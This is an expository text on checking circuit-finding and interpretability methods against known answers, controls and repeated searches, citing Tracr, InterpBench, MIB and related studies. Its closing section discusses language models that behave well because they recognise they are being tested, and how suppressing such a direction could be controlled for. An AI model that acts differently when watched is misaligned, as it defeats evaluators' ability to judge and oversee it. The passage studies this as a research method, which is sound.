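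Some claims about a component require evidence from its training history. To say that a component is left over from an earlier strategy, we need to know what that strategy was. The selected-effects claim that a head copies tokens because copying lowered the loss while its weights were growing also depends on what happened during training. Checkpoints can support both claims.

Finding out how training would have gone otherwise requires intervening during training. Most questions that matter to someone about to train another model are of this kind. For example, whether delaying syntactic attention would help a new BERT model, and for how many steps, depends on how gradient descent responds, so Chen and colleagues had to train models with different delays to find out.

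## Checking the methods: known answers, controls and repetition

A search for a circuit always returns something, and in an ordinary language model nobody knows the right answer to compare it with. Researchers can still check a method by trying it on a network whose mechanism they already know, comparing its result with that of a control that should show no effect, or repeating the work with other data or another method.

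### Compiling a program into a network

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short, readable programs into transformer weights. One of the programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For "xacx", it should output 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Tracr translates each step of the program separately. Marking the "x" tokens needs information from only one position at a time, so it becomes an MLP block that writes 1 at each "x" and 0 elsewhere. Averaging the marks needs information from other positions, so it becomes an attention head. Every variable gets its own place in the residual stream, which has 14 entries here: 12 for the input, one for the mark and one for the answer.

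The compiled network also has an attention layer at the start and an MLP block at the end that do nothing and are there only because the architecture requires them. A good search method should find the working MLP block and the working head, and give the two idle layers a score of zero.

Compiled networks are unusually easy to analyse, though, because most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features overlap. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer entries. The "x"-counting network worked about as well with 6 entries as with 14.

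A network compiled to sort numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but the average cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, even though it had been trained to match those outputs as well as the original's answers. The original program marked each token's new position by switching on one entry out of several, whereas the compressed network seems to have stored the position as a single number. The researchers could therefore no longer use the program as an exact description of how the network worked. They recommend treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a method, not as full validation.

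### Training a network to contain a circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 86 small transformers, each trained to contain a circuit chosen in advance. The circuits for 85 of them come from compiled programs, and the other circuit is a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit from GPT-2 small.

The training loss has three parts. The first rewards right answers. The second penalises any difference between the network's output and the program's after an interchange intervention on both. The third, which Gupta and colleagues added, swaps the activations of components outside the circuit and penalises any change in the output.

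The third part of the loss is needed to penalise components outside the intended circuit that affect the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and we want one component, h, to compute this alone. The network's output is h + u − w, where u and w are two other components. If h = 3x + 2 and u = w = x, the output is always right. Replacing h with its value from another input also gives the right result, because u and w still cancel. But replacing u alone in the same way changes the output, even though u isn't in the intended circuit.

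In the networks trained without the third part, components outside the circuit affected the output. Gupta and colleagues trained each of their 16 main networks with the third part included until the network passed every swap, inside and outside the circuit, on held-out data.

Even these circuits are an incomplete reference for checking methods, because which components matter depends on the type of ablation. Only components in the circuit had an effect under mean ablation, but some components outside it also had an effect under zero ablation. The training allows a component outside the circuit to contribute a constant, since swapping a constant between inputs changes nothing, and zero ablation removes that constant.

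Gupta and colleagues checked whether their InterpBench networks resemble ordinarily trained ones. In the example they show, the distribution of weights in an InterpBench network's MLP block was very close to that of an ordinary network and far from that of a compiled one. They also ran the same circuit search on all three kinds of network, ablated everything the search rejected, and measured accuracy at different thresholds. On 11 tasks, the ordinary networks' accuracy correlated better with that of the InterpBench networks than with that of the compiled ones.

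These checks show that the InterpBench networks are more realistic than compiled ones, but each is very small and does only one task. Language models use the same components for many tasks, which is a large part of why their circuits are hard to separate.

### Which methods found the known circuits

Gupta and colleagues tested five search methods on the 16 main networks. They measured each method by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random connection inside the circuit higher than a random one outside it. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

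ACDC, which tests connections by patching them, did significantly better than three of the other four methods. The difference between ACDC and the fourth, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), was not significant. Plain edge attribution patching did poorly.

Plain attribution patching may have done poorly because of how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because training had continued until every swap succeeded. Plain attribution patching relies on a single gradient, so it could fail on these networks and still work on an ordinary model. This weakens their suggestion that a method that fails on InterpBench will also fail on the largest language models.

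The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests methods on a network trained to contain a known indirect-object circuit. It also tests them on ordinary models, including GPT-2 small and three larger models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing arithmetic, and answering simple multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions.

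In the ordinary models they had to score circuits by behaviour. They keep the circuit's connections, patch all the others from a second prompt with a different answer, and measure the logit difference m between the two answers. Then

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty)

where m_empty is the result when everything is patched. If the full model scores 4, the fully patched model −4 and the circuit 2, the faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. To avoid favouring one circuit size, they compute this for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. The distance score is the area between the resulting curve and 1, so 0 is best.

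| Method | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | Indirect objects, GPT-2 (distance, lower is better) | Indirect objects, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blending the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
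| EAP-IG, blending the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned mask over all connections | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The version of EAP-IG that blends activations was best at finding the known circuit and did well in most of the ordinary models. On the harder science questions in Llama, however, it did worse than plain attribution patching, with a distance of 0.37 compared with 0.18. Based on all the results, Mueller and colleagues recommend the version that blends the inputs, which is also faster.

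Small differences in the first column mean little, because random scores gave an AUROC of 0.44 when they should give about 0.5, and the results come from only one network. Plain attribution patching also did slightly better than the recommended version of EAP-IG in that network, but it did poorly across the 16 networks of Gupta and colleagues.

The exact method's score of 0.28 is the oddest result, because attribution patching, which only approximates exact patching, scored higher. A score that far below 0.5 means that connections in the circuit usually ranked below the others. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, since exact patching is slow. They also note that exact patching measures each connection separately, and single effects don't reliably predict the effect of patching many connections together. But attribution patching also estimates connections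 separately, so this can't by itself explain its higher score.

A second part of the benchmark tests methods for finding a variable inside an activation. For the position of the right answer in the easier science questions, the best layer of Gemma gave an interchange accuracy of 88% with distributed alignment search, 80% with selected neurons, and 70% with sparse autoencoder features. For the answer itself, selected neurons reached 99% and distributed alignment search 94%. Sparse autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over neurons.

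Low accuracy in this part could mean that the method failed or that the hypothesis is wrong. One hypothesis was that models add two-digit numbers by carrying a one. If they do, replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, should change the output from 42 to 32. The best method reached only 65% accuracy in Llama. It may have failed to locate the carry, or Llama may not add by carrying. To measure how well the method finds a carry, we would have to test it on a network known to use one.

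### Scores from the 2025 competition

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores from four existing methods, and this did well on the benchmark's other measure, the area *under* the faithfulness curve. On indirect objects in GPT-2, the averaging method scored 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs.

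A score above 1 on this measure means that a circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This can happen if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the copy-suppression heads. The measure is useful for finding components that help with a task, but a circuit that outperforms the model is a poor description of it. The distance score is the relevant one for judging how well a circuit describes the model.

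Results also varied greatly between models. A method that traces whole paths from input to output had a distance of 0.02 on the indirect object task in GPT-2, one of the best results, but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen. Testing it only on GPT-2, as many studies do, would have been very misleading.

### Random components and other tasks' circuits

When ablating a circuit lowers accuracy, its components may do something particular to the task, every task may need them, or the model may fail when it loses that many components, whichever they are. Li and Subramani designed controls to separate these explanations.

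They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every component and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of the examples. They then zeroed the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

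The first control was a random set of components from outside the circuit, with the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks. They define necessity as

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy

If accuracy is 100% in the intact model, 70% after the random ablation and 20% after the circuit ablation, necessity is 0.5. The second control was to ablate the circuits of the five other tasks. The whole analysis was run with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching, and once for whole components and once for single MLP neurons.

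| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, relevance patching | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity (mean) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Extra damage from a task's own circuit, compared with other tasks' circuits (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

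The circuits made of whole components recurred across examples but were hardly specific to their task, since removing other tasks' circuits did nearly as much damage. A researcher who had used only the random control would have concluded from the 0.56 that these circuits explained how the models did each task. The neuron circuits were specific to their task, but few of the neurons in one example's circuit recurred in the others.

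The random control has a problem at this circuit size. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit that EAP-IG found contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, so no set outside the circuit can contain any. The Gemma circuits have a similar problem because they consist almost entirely of MLP blocks and use most of those available. In these cases, necessity partly reflects the difference between losing MLP blocks and losing attention heads, so the 0.56 probably overstates how much the choice of components matters.

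The circuits may also lack specificity largely because they are so big. Removing most of a model's MLP blocks would probably damage performance on any task, whichever task's circuit they came from. For relevance patching, the overall gap was 5.4 points, but it was about 13 points in each of the two Gemma models and close to zero in the other three.

Li and Subramani have better evidence from a further test, in which they ablated only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. This generally harmed performance on the other tasks at least as much as on the task whose circuit contained the components. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so the test can detect task-specific components when a circuit contains them.

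Li and Subramani also examined the 17 components that appeared in all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words regardless of the task. Li and Subramani suggest that models may reuse general-purpose parts, in which case the overlap would reflect how the models work rather than a failure of the search.

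### Why neuron circuits rarely recur

Ablating a task's circuit can have no effect even when the model depends heavily on the circuits for single examples. Li and Subramani found this when they tested sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. Ablating the 256 features shared by the indirect-object examples left accuracy at 100%. But when they ablated each example's own top features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20. A fall of 12 divides the probability by about 160,000.

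They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, which is the same in every example, while the features that select a name differ between examples. Averaging over examples therefore removed the features that select the name. This is a limitation of describing a task by a fixed list of parts. It doesn't show that the model solves each example in an unrelated way, because the model could use different features each time but combine them by the same rule.

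On the other measures, the features behaved much like neurons. Removing a task's own feature circuit reduced accuracy on that task more than removing other tasks' circuits did, by a margin of 28% of the intact accuracy, compared with 30% for neurons. The feature circuits were about a tenth of the size of the neuron circuits, so they give a shorter description, but they were not noticeably more specific to their tasks.

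### Randomly initialised networks

An untrained network has learned nothing, so a method for finding learned structure should give different results on trained and untrained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to sparse autoencoders. They trained the autoencoders on activations from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and from several randomised versions of the same models.

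To score a feature, they had a language model write a description of the texts that activate it. They then showed a language model more texts with certain tokens highlighted, and asked it to judge from the description whether the highlighted tokens activate the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks were similar. The scores were close to chance only in a further control, where every token received a new random vector each time it appeared.

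The comparison shows that a high score is not evidence that training built the feature. The descriptions of the random network's features could still be correct, because a random network turns the same token into the same starting vector each time, and its later layers can preserve much of that information. A feature described as "active on the word *river*" may well be active on that word.

The trained and random networks also had different features. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained networks, features in later layers were less tied to single tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. In the random networks, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens across layers. A measure of abstractness can therefore distinguish trained from random networks when the description scores could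 not.

The result also depends on the model. In the smallest Pythia models, the random networks did score lower. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which description scores clearly separated trained and random one-layer transformers, and another study in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones.

The choice of random network also matters. Heap and colleagues tested networks with new random weights that matched the mean and variance of the trained ones, and also tested Pythia's starting weights. On several measures, the networks with matched weights were closer to the trained model. Trained weights can be much larger or smaller than starting weights, so a comparison with starting weights mixes the effects of learning and scale.

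An untrained language model is a poor control for ablation because it predicts text so badly that removing a component can hardly make it worse. A researcher can instead randomise one part of a trained model, as Makelov and colleagues did with an MLP block. Their search for a direction still succeeded in the randomised block, so its success in the original block was not evidence that the block had learned to carry the signal.

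### Two scores that share a term

A relationship between two measurements can also arise from the way they are calculated. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) examined whether ablations damage a language model's comprehension and production of text together. The preprint withdraws its evidence that they do, because the comprehension and production scores both included the log-probability of the same target word.

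Suppose the two scores are t + a and t + b, where t is the shared term and a and b are unrelated. If all three have equal variance, the scores have a correlation of 0.5. If t has four times the variance of either a or b, the correlation is 0.8. These correlations can arise even if comprehension and production are unconnected. In Saldaña Ulloa's data, the shared term explained most of the variation in both scores.

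A comparison with random ablations wouldn't necessarily catch the mistake, because those ablations would produce the same built-in correlation. The comparison would help only if the researcher tested whether the correlation was higher than in the random case. Saldaña Ulloa tried other ways of calculating the damage, but found that none gave a valid test.

### Repeating the search

Running the same search on different examples is a simple way to find unstable results. One team in the 2025 competition noticed that a connection's EAP-IG score could be positive on some examples and negative on others from the same task. A positive score means the connection helps the model reach the right answer, and a negative score means it hinders the model, so an average near zero could hide large, opposite effects.

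To check for this, the team used bootstrapping: they repeatedly resampled the training examples, recalculated the scores each time, and discarded connections whose sign was inconsistent. The resulting circuits usually matched the full models' behaviour closely, with distances of 0.01 to 0.04 on the indirect-object task in all four models. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama the distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. The team also changed how it selected connections, so these results don't isolate the effect of bootstrapping.

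Discarding unstable connections can be a mistake. A connection that helps with one kind of example and hurts with another may have a real function that depends on the input. Repeating the search separately on each kind of example would distinguish this from noise.

Changing the search method can alter a circuit more than changing the task, as we saw with attribution patching. For the same task, the circuits found by Li and Subramani's two methods had an overlap of 0.23 for whole components and only 0.16 for neurons. Much of the difference in components is in the MLP blocks, and EAP-IG includes more of these than the other method does.

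Li and Subramani's main results depended less on the choice of ablation than the membership of any particular circuit depends on the search method. When they ablated with averages instead of zeros, the falls in accuracy for whole-component circuits correlated at 0.97 with the original falls. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 1.6 and 6.9 points more than ablating other tasks' circuits, compared with 0.7 and 5.4 points with zeros.

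Faithfulness scores can be much less stable. Li and Subramani cite Miller and colleagues (2024), who showed that standard measures of circuit quality can be fragile, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark contains a striking example. Mueller and colleagues ran edge attribution patching with three different replacement values:

| Replacement value during the search | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | Indirect objects, GPT-2 (distance, lower is better) |
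|---|---|---|
| Activation from a second prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Optimised constant | 0.77 | 0.30 |

Patching from a second prompt was about ten times better on the distance score but slightly worse when judged against the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues expected it to do well on the distance score, because that test also patches everything outside the circuit with activations from a second prompt. A good score can therefore arise because the search and the test use the same kind of patching. The two results come from different networks, so they don't prove that the ranking in GPT-2 is wrong, but researchers should report a circuit's faithfulness together with the ablation that produced it.

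### Statistical tests

Li and Subramani also cite Shi and colleagues (2024), who proposed statistical tests for a circuit's necessity, sufficiency and minimality. Random controls allow a simple test of this general kind. Suppose we ablate a circuit and 19 random sets of the same size and type, and ablating the circuit does the most damage. If the circuit were no different from a random set, this would happen only 5% of the time. With 99 random sets, the probability would be 1%.

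The test is valid only if it uses examples that played no part in finding the circuit. The search selects components with large effects on its own examples, and some of those effects will be due to chance. Li and Subramani avoided this problem by measuring accuracy on separate examples.

Beating random components is weak evidence that a circuit is specific to its task, because almost any search that finds important components will pass this test, including one that returns the same MLP blocks for every task. Comparing the circuit with other tasks' circuits is a harder test and gives more evidence about the particular task.

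The number of test questions limits how small a difference we can detect. With 200 questions, 0.7 percentage points is between one and two answers, so such a gap for one task in one model would mean nothing. Li and Subramani's figure is more informative because it averages over 30 combinations of model and task. But these aren't 30 independent experiments, because two of the models are fine-tuned versions of two others, and the two sets of science questions come from the same benchmark.

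### Random directions and the sense of being tested

These controls are useful in safety testing. A language model might behave well in a test because it has recognised that it is being tested. If researchers can find a direction in its activations that represents being tested, they can suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. The obvious control is to suppress random directions as well, to check whether the change came from this particular direction or from disturbing the model at all.

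A control has to disturb the network's activations as much as the intervention it is compared with. In a residual stream with 4,000 entries, a random direction accounts for on average 1/4,000, or 0.025%, of a vector's squared length. If the direction of interest accounts for 2%, deleting it removes 80 times as much, so deleting a random direction is a poor control. It is fairer to measure how large a change deleting the direction of interest makes, then add a change of the same length in a random direction.

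Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model misbehaves in 4% of runs normally and in 20% when the direction is suppressed. If 20 random changes of the same size give rates between 2% and 7%, the increase probably isn't just an effect of disturbing the model. But the direction might also represent fiction, suspicion or caution, and suppressing any of these could affect behaviour. Random directions can't rule this out, just as random components couldn't show that a circuit was specific to its task. To rule it out, the researchers would need to suppress directions for these other concepts too and check that misbehaviour rises less.
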